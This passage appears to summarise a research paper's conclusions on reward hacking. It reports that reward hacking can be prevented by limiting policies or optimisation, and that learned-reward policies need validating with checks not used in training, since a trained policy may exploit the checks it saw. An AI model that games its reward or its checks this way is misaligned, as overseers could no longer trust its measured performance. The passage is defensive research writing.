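They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting the amount of optimisation, or using methods that don't optimise a reward. They also recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. The validation should include checks not used in training, since the policy may have learned to exploit those that were.
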